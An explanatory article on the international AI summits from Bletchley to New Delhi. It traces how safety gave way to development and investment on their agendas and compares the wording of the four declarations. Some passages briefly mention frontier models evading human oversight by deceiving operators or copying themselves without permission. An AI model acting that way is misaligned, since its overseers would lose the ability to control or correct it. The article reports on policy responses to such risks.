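# The 2026 New Delhi AI summit and the move from safety to development

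## What the Bletchley and Seoul summits set out to do

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss how to handle advanced artificial intelligence. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Geneva is to host the next in 2027. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit, and the declaration that governments endorsed there (2026) does not contain the word "safety".

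The Bletchley and Seoul summits focused more on safety than the New Delhi summit did, but safety was not their only concern. Delegates at Bletchley also discussed development and access to AI, and six months later in Seoul, governments included innovation and inclusion alongside safety in their declaration.

### Frontier AI, frontier risk and safety institutes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the category changes as the technology advances. The UK government's introduction to the Bletchley meeting, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), described them as models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed" the abilities of today's most advanced ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticized the term as "an undefinable moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation, according to Infosecurity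 Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

One way to define the term is by the amount of computing power used to train a model. Belfield (2024) explained in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators like this measure because they can know the size of a training run in advance, whereas they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. By 2024 a common threshold for extra scrutiny was 10^26 arithmetic operations, about five times what OpenAI's GPT-4 had needed, but the Bletchley signatories did not set a threshold.

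Frontier risk is the severe harm that frontier AI models could cause or enable, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. The British organisers divided it into misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when people use a model to cause harm, for example by getting its help with a biological attack. Loss of control is when advanced systems stop acting in line with human values and intentions. The UK government deliberately left misinformation, bias and mass automation to domestic policy and to bodies already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

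An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain announced the first one a week before the Bletchley summit. Several of these bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names.

### Why Britain called a summit

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the idea of a global AI summit to a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 proposed holding one in London on the ethical use of AI. Nothing came of the proposal at the time. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, ministers still thought it "premature" to regulate the models behind such systems.

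In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside those of pandemics and nuclear war. The same month they met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one in June. Critics later pointed out that the companies the summit was meant to scrutinise had helped bring it about.

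A week before the meeting, Sunak (2023) gave his reasons for holding it in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most unlikely and extreme cases humanity could lose control of it altogether, though he told people not to lose sleep over this last danger. He also objected that only the developers were testing their models, and said governments should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". Yet he refused to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. To gain that understanding first, he planned for the new institute to test models and for an expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the science. The summit was to produce a first international statement on the risks.

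The Bletchley summit also reflected Sunak's ambition, stated in June, to make Britain the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, found this hard to reconcile with Britain's lack of any such regulation, and called for binding requirements on AI companies.

The guest list caused more argument within Sunak's party than the agenda did. Ritchie and colleagues recount that Conservative hawks opposed inviting China, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without Beijing would mean far less. China attended and endorsed the declaration. The organisers also invited countries well outside the usual rich-country clubs. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine countries at Bletchley that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body: China, Indonesia, Kenya,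 Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. India, which was about to chair the Global Partnership, also attended.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley

In the declaration, the signatories attributed the risks to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which could differ. They also welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

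Delegates were more candid in the first day's roundtables, whose conclusions the UK government published in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Those who discussed misuse thought that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for less skilled people, and expected the problem to grow. The group on loss of control, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, judged that the models of 2023 posed no existential risk because they needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time. It found too little evidence to rule out such a risk from future models, and raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development. A third group, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, described the social effects of frontier AI as an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights and equality.

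The firmest result came from a smaller meeting on the second day. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, but not China or India. All the companies are American or American-owned except France's Mistral AI. Firstpost's *What is the Bletchley Declaration from UK's global AI safety summit* reports that Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had already said that some sessions where like-minded countries were working together might not suit China.

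These governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. Each would be responsible for models developed in its own country, under its own laws, and planned to share results with other countries where the models would be used. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described this as agreement on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released", which is stronger than the statement, where governments "plan" to act "depending on their circumstances". No government gained the power to stop a release, and the participants set no consequences for a bad result. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that it was unclear which models would be tested,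 or when.

The arrangement also offered little to countries without a frontier developer. They could hope to see test results that others thought safe to share, and perhaps to get help building their own testing capacity.

Several participants thought voluntary promises would eventually need to be legally binding. Others suggested that governments might treat a model as dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, or test it partway through training. The chair put these tougher proposals off to the next summits, in Korea and France, in a list of unfinished business that ended with how to make sure the broadest range of people benefited from AI. The chair did not say which issues later hosts should take up first.

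Development was a minor part of the Bletchley summit. Participants discussed how AI would affect poorer countries that had limited access to the technology needed to build it, and some ranked access to data and computing power among the most critical conditions for AI safety. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa.

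People worried about the harms AI was already causing also wanted a wider agenda. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech at the US embassy in London and asked whether it was not "existential" for a pensioner to lose a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. CSIS reported that most of the civil society organisations in London were not invited to the summit and met at the British Library instead. Some saw the summit's narrow scope as proof that powerful companies had captured the subject of AI safety. These critics mostly wanted more regulation, sooner, whereas developing countries wanted access to the technology, which a host could offer without regulating anyone.

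### What Seoul added

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers in person on the second. The UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists the leaders' session as "Building on the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", a title that already added innovation and inclusion to safety.

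The leaders' text at Seoul, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" that international talks on AI should all cover. Ten countries and the EU signed it, the same governments that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. Other members of the broad Bletchley coalition, including China and India, did not sign.

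The same group announced a plan for an international network of AI safety institutes. The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), lists what the members might do together: exchange information about models and their risks, monitor harms and safety incidents, build evaluations jointly and make their testing methods compatible. Compatibility matters because institutes that test the same model by unrelated methods can't make much use of each other's results. Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had institutes by then, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), and Britain's had £100 million of initial funding. The wording was again loose, as the signatories had a "shared ambition" to develop a network but set no date.

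The next day, ministers from a larger group of 27 countries, including India, issued their own statement. China sent representatives and joined the discussion but was not among the 27. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) recorded only that Britain looked forward to "continued engagement" with China.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) shows most clearly how the agenda widened, because it gives each of the three goals its own heading. The sections on innovation and inclusivity cover AI in public services, retraining for workers, energy-efficient chips, easier access to AI resources for small firms and researchers, and a larger role for developing countries. Skills, energy use and access to resources were topics again in New Delhi.

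Safety still had the longest of the Seoul statement's three parts, and the ministers were more specific about it than the Bletchley signatories had been. They described models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. They also planned to work out thresholds for severe risk. Sixteen AI companies made their own safety promises. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) therefore treated Seoul as a precedent for an agenda that keeps its focus on advanced AI and adds the opportunities.

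The two hosts described the result differently, and the agreed text supports either reading. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, called it the start of "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda", which made innovation and inclusion additions to a safety process. Lee Jong-Ho, the Korean science minister, said the participants had established safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance, which made safety one of three goals.

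### What a summit declaration can do

These documents are what lawyers call soft law, not treaties. They set out principles and guidelines that may shape conduct but that no court will enforce. In a lawyer's note written days after the first summit, O'Keeffe (2023) called the Bletchley Declaration voluntary and without "legislative teeth". In the week of that summit, President Biden signed a binding executive order that required American developers of models more powerful than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests.

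A declaration records what governments, including rivals, are willing to endorse publicly, and it can set the agenda for later work. It can also create expectations. The organisers in Seoul planned to ask some participants to report on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley promises, and companies in Seoul agreed to present their risk management plans at the Paris summit. Velasco and colleagues attributed the early summits' success to this regular follow-up, the gap the summits filled among other AI forums, and the action they drew from governments and companies. Their judgement calls for some caution because one of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leads the scientific report that Bletchley commissioned, but the sequence of promises and follow-up is documented.

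The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a much harsher assessment, describing the Bletchley Declaration as a jumble of platitudes that committed governments only to working together and did not improve on existing UNESCO and OECD principles. This is a mostly fair description of the commitments, but it omits the declaration's warning about catastrophic harm. It also omits the institutes that Britain and the United States set up alongside the declaration, which had staff and budgets and did not depend on the wording of any communiqué. A change of wording at a later summit is therefore good evidence of what governments would agree to say together, but weaker evidence of what each was doing at home.

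The expectations set at the summits would also last only if someone kept following up on them. The series had no secretariat, membership rules or fixed way of choosing hosts, and each host decided whom to invite and what to discuss. Velasco and colleagues thought this freedom had helped win commitment from heads of government. Shortly before Paris, they also warned that the focus could drift and that future hosts might lack the first hosts' expertise in AI safety. The Bletchley signatories had resolved to address frontier risk through "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later host used that name.

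## How Paris and New Delhi set their agendas

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and named it the AI Action Summit. Britain and South Korea had already dropped "safety" from the title in 2024, when they called their meeting the AI Seoul Summit, but France was the first host to replace it with another aim. *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), published by USISPF, a business group that promotes trade between the United States and India, describes the change from "safety" to "action" as a sign of a wider shift from reducing risk to pursuing opportunity.

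The documents and speeches from France and India show what each host wanted from its summit. They are weaker evidence of what delegates discussed, and the hosts wrote many of them as publicity. But each host controlled its own programme, so its plans show how it ranked safety against its other aims.

### Safety as one of five workstreams in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron listed four priorities for the Paris summit in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. One was to build trusted AI, "following on from the Bletchley Park and Seoul Summits". The others were to share AI's benefits widely, give countries independent access to AI, and agree on an inclusive way of governing it.

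Five envoys prepared the Paris summit, each with a workstream. Public Interest AI covered shared datasets, open models and other tools that any country could use. Future of Work covered jobs, training and talks between employers and workers. Innovation and Culture covered the spread of AI through business, copyright, and payment for artists. Global Governance of AI was meant to coordinate the many overlapping international initiatives. Safety came under the fifth workstream, Trusted AI.

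The organisers credited Bletchley with starting work on a scientific consensus about AI. They now wanted common safety standards and technical tools that anyone could use. They promised results on cybersecurity and on the "serious risks that could result from malicious use", and planned to review companies' existing safety commitments. They also scheduled a second-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security experts would work through cyber crises involving AI systems.

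The organisers' plan for Trusted AI did not mention loss of human control, which had been half of the British agenda in 2023. It did include discrimination and the manipulation of information, which Britain had left out. Safety took up less of the programme but was defined more broadly. The organisers still called safety and security "central to trust", and regarded trust as a precondition for their other goals.

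### What France announced, and what India contributed

France also used the summit to attract investors. Four of the press kit's 25 pages advertise the country's start-ups, supercomputers and cheap nuclear electricity, and mention a bill to speed up planning permission for data centres. Macron described AI as a question of "sovereignty and strategic independence". At the summit he said private investors had pledged nearly €110 billion for AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched a €200 billion investment plan for Europe.

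The main public-interest announcement was Current AI, a foundation with $400 million to support open datasets and tools. Its backers included the governments of India, Kenya and Nigeria. France and two UN agencies started a Coalition for Sustainable AI, which 11 countries and 37 technology companies joined. The organisers had warned that AI's energy use was on an "untenable trajectory" and might grow tenfold between 2023 and 2026. Neither initiative dealt with frontier risk.

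India had a large part in the Paris summit. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired it with Macron. Indian officials sat on the steering committee, took part in all five working groups and co-chaired the one on global governance. The organisers complained that only seven countries belonged to all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 belonged to none. They also reported strong demand from developing countries for AI services and skills, and objected to the concentration of the AI market "in the hands of a few private actors". India made the same complaints a year later, when it was the sole host.

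### Three sutras and seven chakras

India had begun a public consultation on its summit by June 2025. The organisers consulted more than 500 organisations and held discussions in cities including Cape Town, Oslo and Tokyo, according to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* (2025). Carnegie India, a think tank, ran an official pre-summit event with the Indian foreign ministry. The main themes were in place by 25 September, when ministers unveiled the logo, as Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025) records.

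The organisers called the three themes sutras, a Sanskrit word for threads or guiding sayings. "People" meant rights, trust and access to services. "Planet" meant energy-efficient AI and help with climate change, and "Progress" meant innovation and economic growth. Governments had already invoked the first two, as "People and the Planet", in the Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

Seven topics, called chakras, or wheels, sat below the sutras, and each had an intergovernmental working group. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, explained them eight days before the opening in *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

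| Chakra | Stated aim |
|---|---|
| Human capital | Teach AI skills and help workers change jobs |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | Design AI that serves and represents diverse communities |
| Safe and trusted AI | Build trust through transparency, accountability and shared safeguards |
| Science | Speed up research with AI and share the results |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Reduce AI's use of resources and strengthen climate resilience |
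| Democratizing AI resources | Widen access to the basic resources for building AI, such as computing power and data |
| AI for economic development and social good | Raise productivity and spread useful applications |

India chaired all seven groups, with co-chairs from about 14 other countries. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, a government think tank, led the group on economic growth, and Saurabh Garg, the top civil servant at the statistics ministry, led the group on AI resources. According to the Press Information Bureau, more than 100 countries took part in the groups in some way.

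Safety was one of five topics in Paris and one of seven in New Delhi, but these fractions understate the change. Paris had a separate workstream for global governance, whereas the safety group in New Delhi was also responsible for strengthening governments' capacity to govern AI. The content also differed. The Press Information Bureau illustrated the safety topic with 13 Indian projects on problems such as bias and transparency, and with the AI safety institute that India was setting up. It also included a scheme to make AI affordable for informal workers, which has little to do with safety. The Bureau's document does not mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control.

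Safety remained in the official plans, however. Two months earlier, the Press Information Bureau (2025) had listed it first among the issues the chakras would cover. The programme also had a series of sessions called International AI Safety Coordination. At the last of these, on 20 February, ministers and safety experts discussed how developing countries could jointly shape safety standards instead of merely following them, according to Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026). The official summary of that session also included a warning that frontier AI was advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it. Participants could therefore raise frontier risk in New Delhi, even though the host had not made it a priority.

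### A summit with an exhibition attached

The event ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. The first three days had an exhibition and many panels, with a research symposium on the 18th. On the 19th, Modi gave the opening speech, and political leaders and company executives held their own meetings. The government gave its closing press conference on the 20th but kept the exhibition open for an extra day because many people wanted to see it.

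More than 300 exhibitors came from 30 countries, and the symposium drew around 250 research submissions from Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to The Tribune's *3 Sutras, 7 Chakras anchor India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The organisers ran three competitions to find AI applications that could spread widely. Modi announced that three Indian companies had launched AI models or apps during the summit. The government said it would add more than 20,000 AI chips to the 38,000 it already offered to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices.

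Lokmat Times reported that more than 250,000 people had registered and the organisers had scheduled 460 parallel sessions. Heads of state from more than 20 countries took part, along with over 100 chief executives. The attendance figure is hard to compare with the thousand or so participants in Paris, because it counts registrations and many of these people probably came for the exhibition. But the summits had already started to grow in France. *France's AI Action Summit*, from CSIS, mentions around 100 side events spread over about ten days.

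### Growing rich before growing old

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, gave the clearest account of the country's reasons in a December 2025 interview, which appears in CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025). He said India had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety and other issues" and wanted to concentrate on what AI could do for human development. He added that Modi had repeatedly told officials not to look at AI with fear.

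Krishnan's economic argument begins with demography. A country with many workers and few pensioners can grow quickly, but it loses this advantage as its people age. In the edited speech *S. Krishnan, Secretary, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology*, he said AI "may be the last window" for the Global South to achieve lasting prosperity before its population ages. In GZERO Media's *India's race to leverage AI by 2047*, he said India risked "growing old without ever having grown rich" if it did not use AI to become a developed country by 2047.

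Krishnan expected AI to help poor countries because they lack skilled people. Diagnostic software could help a small number of doctors treat more patients with better results, and AI could help teachers give children better lessons. He also hoped for cheaper credit. Banks have trouble judging whether a street vendor who has no financial records can repay a loan. Mobile payments now create those records, and AI could analyse them at little cost. India already had the digital identity and payment systems to build these services on, and Krishnan thought other developing countries could copy them.

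He offered India's way of supplying computing power as another model. The government promised to buy computing time from private companies at about 78 cents an hour, roughly half the world price, instead of building one large public facility. Within a year the companies had installed nearly 38,000 chips.

Krishnan's interviewer cited a Pew survey in which 50% of Americans, but only 19% of Indians, were more concerned than excited about AI. Krishnan explained the difference by saying that AI mainly threatens office jobs, which make up a smaller share of employment in India than in rich countries. At Carnegie India's event the same week, Sunil Wadhwani, who founded an Indian institute for applied AI, warned that AI was automating entry-level work in law, accounting and coding faster than new jobs appeared. That is a serious concern for India because it has a large software industry.

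Krishnan argues that slow adoption also does harm, and that poor countries would suffer most of it. Neither this argument nor the others show that frontier risk is small. A government could accept Krishnan's argument and still want someone to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities. His argument explains why India gave priority to diffusion, the spread of AI use through the economy and public services, but not why the written plans for its safety group left out weapons and loss of control.

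In his opening speech, which his office published as *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (PMINDIA, 2026), Modi divided the world into people who see fear in AI and people who see fortune in it, and declared that "India sees fortune in AI." He compared AI to nuclear power, which has both destroyed and benefited, and wanted humans to keep control of it. The specific dangers he named were harm to children and deepfakes, for which he proposed labels like those on food. The Free Press Journal's *'AI Is A Shared Resource For Humanity, Must Be Ethical'* (2026), published that evening, covers his other address of the day, to the leaders' session, where he called for transparent "glass box" safety rules.

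Modi also argued for openness. He said that some countries and companies treat AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret, whereas India believes that millions of young people could make it "safer and better" if developers shared their code. Sharing code works well for finding bugs and biases, but the argument is less convincing for the misuse that worried the Bletchley delegates, because anyone who can download a powerful model can also try to remove its safeguards.

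### Guidelines before laws

India's domestic policy followed the same order of priorities. In November 2025 the IT ministry released 68 pages of AI governance guidelines, which Krishnan summed up for CSIS as a decision not to "rush headlong" into tight regulation. He thought existing laws dealt with many problems. The Information Technology Act covers deepfakes, for example, and a recent data protection act covers privacy. In other areas he considered new legislation premature and preferred to rely on companies to comply voluntarily.

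The guidelines have seven "sutras", separate from the summit's three, and aim to make AI an "enabler" of development, growth and competitiveness, according to Free Press Journal's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. They also propose a group to coordinate policy across government, an expert committee, and enough money for the new safety institute to develop tests and draft standards.

Sunak had been just as reluctant to regulate before Bletchley, but he prioritized testing frontier models, whereas the Indian guidelines start from the benefits of adoption.

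India did impose binding rules on one kind of harm, that from AI-generated content on social media. Shortly before the summit, the IT ministry ordered platforms to label such content permanently and to remove it within three hours of an official complaint, or two hours if the content was sexual. The journalist Murali Krishnan (2026), in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*, reported that the rules took effect on 20 February, during the summit. One researcher told him that platforms would probably remove more content than they should, at the expense of Indians' rights.

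### Investment, standing and a third way

India stood to gain investment from the summit, as well as a better global conversation about development. The Press Information Bureau said in January 2026 that the event should help make the country a "global hub" for building and using AI. India needs the investment. It produces about a fifth of the world's data but has only about 3% of its data-centre capacity, according to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*. The government listed data-centre projects by Microsoft, Amazon and Google as evidence of progress in its guide to the chakras.

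India also cared about its international standing. As early as April 2025, S. Krishnan said in The Tribune's *Besides domestic deployment, India wants to see AI usage in Global South* that India wanted a "leadership position on behalf of the global south". The Permanent Mission of India to the UN justified this by pointing out that most of the world's future AI users will be in developing countries. Murali Krishnan thought India's place in the AI race was more modest than the display in New Delhi suggested, but that the country had shown it wanted a say in how others build and deploy the technology.

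Wadhwani thought India could take a middle path between the two leading AI powers. In his view, large American companies think too little about whether their products reach ordinary people, and China relies on a state-led model. India combines private innovation with state support for health and education, and he thought other countries with limited resources could do the same. He has a stake in this approach because his institute builds such applications.

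Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, told Murali Krishnan that the summit's design "treats global tech companies as equals to national governments". He said this made it seem normal for AI firms to help write the rules that apply to them.

### What New Delhi inherited from Paris

| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Host's aim | AI in the public interest, and French and European independence in AI | AI for development, especially in the Global South, and a leading role for India |
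| Place of safety | Part of Trusted AI, one of five workstreams, with plans on malicious use and cybersecurity | Safe and Trusted AI, one of seven working groups, with plans on transparency, accountability and governance |
| Main announcements | Current AI, the Coalition for Sustainable AI, and large investment pledges for France and the EU | Indian AI models, more subsidised computing power, working-group documents and company investments |

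Singh (2026), of Carnegie India, argues that the New Delhi summit established development as a legitimate basis for global cooperation on AI, when it had previously been treated as something to deal with after safety. In the introduction to the same collection, *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh adds that India gave priority to questions that the earlier, "safety-oriented" summits had not, such as who controls the resources needed to build AI. This distinguishes New Delhi from Bletchley, but not from Paris, where the organisers had made access to those resources one of their main goals.

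India also followed Paris in treating safety as one workstream among several, addressing jobs and energy use, and using the summit to attract investment. Safety's prominence on the formal agenda fell more between Seoul and Paris than between Paris and New Delhi.

In 2026, India became the first developing country to host the summit alone, and it made development the main purpose of the meeting. India added working groups on skills, science and inclusion, and dropped those on culture and global governance. Its written plans for the safety group left out the French references to malicious use and to checking on companies' earlier promises. Macron had presented his work on trusted AI as a continuation of Bletchley, but Krishnan said openly that India wanted to move the emphasis elsewhere.

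## The four declarations compared

Each of the four summits ended with a text that governments jointly endorsed. In the Carnegie India collection that Singh introduced, Tejas Bharadwaj counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi declaration.

These figures are nearly right, but their label is imprecise. The Bletchley figure of 15 is the total for "safe" and "safety", while the exact phrase "AI safety" occurs only four times. The same count for the Seoul text is 12, and it reaches 14 only if one includes the title and the word "safeguards".

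### A recount from the official texts

The UK government publishes the Bletchley and Seoul texts, the Prime Minister of Canada publishes the Paris statement, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) publishes the New Delhi declaration. The counts below leave out titles and lists of countries, and the lengths are approximate.

| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
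| Length in words | 1,135 | 680 | 795 | 915 |
| "Safe" and "safety" | 15 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| The same, per 1,000 words | 13.2 | 17.6 | 7.5 | 0 |
| "AI safety" as a phrase | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| "Risk" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, per 1,000 words | 15.9 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0 |
| "Frontier" | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Security" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "Trust" and related words | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| "Inclusive" | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
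| "Human rights" | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| "Voluntary" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Safety words were most frequent in the Seoul declaration. The text is short, and the leaders kept repeating the summit's three goals. In five of the 12 cases, safety appears in a list with innovation and inclusion. Uses of "risk" fell from 18 at Bletchley to four in Seoul, two of them in the phrase "risk-based". The only risk the Paris statement mentions is to "information integrity", from the spread of false or manipulated content.

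The Paris declaration was the first to omit the word "frontier". From then on, the declarations had no term for the most capable models as a separate class, although the summits had begun because of those models.

The New Delhi declaration uses "voluntary" ten times, three of them with "non-binding". Relative to length, that is almost as often as "safe" and "safety" appear in the Bletchley Declaration. The Bletchley Declaration never uses "voluntary", yet it created no legal duties either. The repetition in New Delhi therefore reflects how anxious governments were to rule out any obligation, rather than a change in legal force.

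Besides safety, the New Delhi declaration also leaves out gender equality, consumer protection, humanitarian law and the danger of market concentration, all of which the Paris participants had mentioned. Singh describes the declaration as centring on "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical AI governance", but of those words it contains only "voluntary".

More surprisingly, the New Delhi declaration is the only one of the four that does not mention the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It also omits the phrases "developing countries" and "Global South". Participants at Bletchley had welcomed policies to help developing countries, and those in Paris had stressed an urgent need to help them. The New Delhi declaration covers more affordable AI resources for "all countries", skills, energy-efficient systems and wide adoption. It is about development in the sense of spreading the technology, and contains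 little about inequality between countries or the rights of the people who will use it.

### The "Secure and Trusted AI" paragraph

The closest thing to a safety section in the New Delhi declaration is a paragraph of about 100 words headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The equivalent paragraph in the Paris statement is shorter, at about 70 words, but more specific. The next table compares what governments wrote about danger in each declaration.

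| | Danger | Who should act | What governments promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Frontier developers above all, with governments building policies and testing tools | Closer cooperation on frontier risk, and support for a research network on frontier AI safety |
| Seoul | A "broad range of risks", not specified | Frontier developers, safety institutes and similar bodies | Support for the institutes, and an effort to link them |
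| Paris | Risks to information integrity | The participants | To "keep addressing" those risks and continue work on transparency |
| New Delhi | None, only "potential security aspects" | Companies, through voluntary measures; nobody in particular for the rest | Nothing specific |

The New Delhi paragraph begins with the idea that secure and trustworthy AI is the foundation for public trust and for larger economic and social benefits. The Paris participants similarly wrote that AI's benefits to economies and societies depended on "advancing Trust and Safety". In both, the reason for making AI trustworthy is that people will then use it and benefit. The Bletchley signatories also wanted the benefits, but they had a separate reason for safety, which was the harm the models might do.

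The first sentence also replaces "safe" with "robust" in a stock phrase. Leaders in Seoul had called for AI that was "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and the Paris statement uses those three adjectives together twice. The New Delhi wording is "secure, trustworthy and robust". Engineers call a system robust if it keeps working under unusual or hostile conditions, which is useful, but a robust model could still help someone plan a biological attack.

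In the second sentence, the participants noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". The Bletchley signatories had used nearly the same words about frontier AI, affirming that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". Each part of the New Delhi wording is weaker, whether or not its drafters were working from the earlier sentence. It has "noting" instead of "affirm", "security aspects" instead of "risks", and "important" instead of "especially urgent", and it omits any reference to taking action.

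Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, quotes this line as "potential security aspects remain important". This slightly overstates the line, because the declaration says only that understanding those aspects remains important.

The participants then recognized "the importance of security in AI systems". Security usually means protection against attackers, whether they steal a model, tamper with it or use it against others. Safety also covers harm that nobody intended, such as a model deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. "Security", as usually understood, therefore leaves out loss of control, one of the two risks that worried the British organisers in 2023.

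Bharadwaj points out that the British and American institutes, under their new names, test models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Officials from those two countries could reasonably read "security aspects" as including these risks. A military reading is less likely. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft of the Paris text that EU governments received three days before that summit, has a footnote restricting it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The New Delhi declaration has no such footnote and does not define "security", so each government could supply its own meaning.

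The New Delhi phrase "industry-led voluntary measures" makes companies the main actors, which was not new. At Bletchley, governments had placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on the developers of unusually powerful systems, and had mentioned safety testing and evaluations as ways to meet it. They had also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. A reader could therefore check whether a company had tested its models or published a plan, but it is hard to think of any company conduct that would fall short of the New Delhi phrase.

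The sentence ends with "technical solutions" and with policy frameworks that encourage innovation and promote the public interest "throughout the AI's lifecycle". The Bletchley signatories had also wanted regulation to be "pro-innovation", so the support for innovation is not a major change. But they had written that safety must be considered "across the AI lifecycle", from design to use. The New Delhi declaration replaces safety with the public interest, a broader aim that could include safety but gives regulators and developers less specific guidance.

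### "Commit", "recognize" and "take note"

Diplomats choose verbs carefully because a government may later have to answer for them. Scholars who study whether governments keep their summit promises define a commitment fairly strictly. *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (Juricevic, 2000) defines it as a "discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent" to take future action towards an identified target. Researchers on the G20 use a similar definition and call such statements "politically binding", which means that breaking one damages a government's credibility but can't be challenged in court. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* suggests that more binding language may lead governments to do more of what they promised.

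Recognizing something is weaker. A government that recognizes a fact accepts that it is true, and one that recognizes an initiative accepts that it exists and has some standing. Recognition does not commit the government to joining or funding the initiative.

"Take note" is even weaker. The phrase caused enough confusion at the United Nations that in 2001 the General Assembly adopted a one-sentence text, *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"*. Under this text, both terms are neutral and "constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The AI summits are not UN meetings and have no such rule, but many of the same foreign ministries negotiate at both and know what the phrase means.

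The New Delhi declaration links each of the seven chakras to one or more initiatives, and it uses no verb stronger than "recognize" for any of them.

| Initiative | Verb in the New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note of |
| Global AI Impact Commons | Take note of |
| Trusted AI Commons, with its guidance note | Recognize the development of |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note of |
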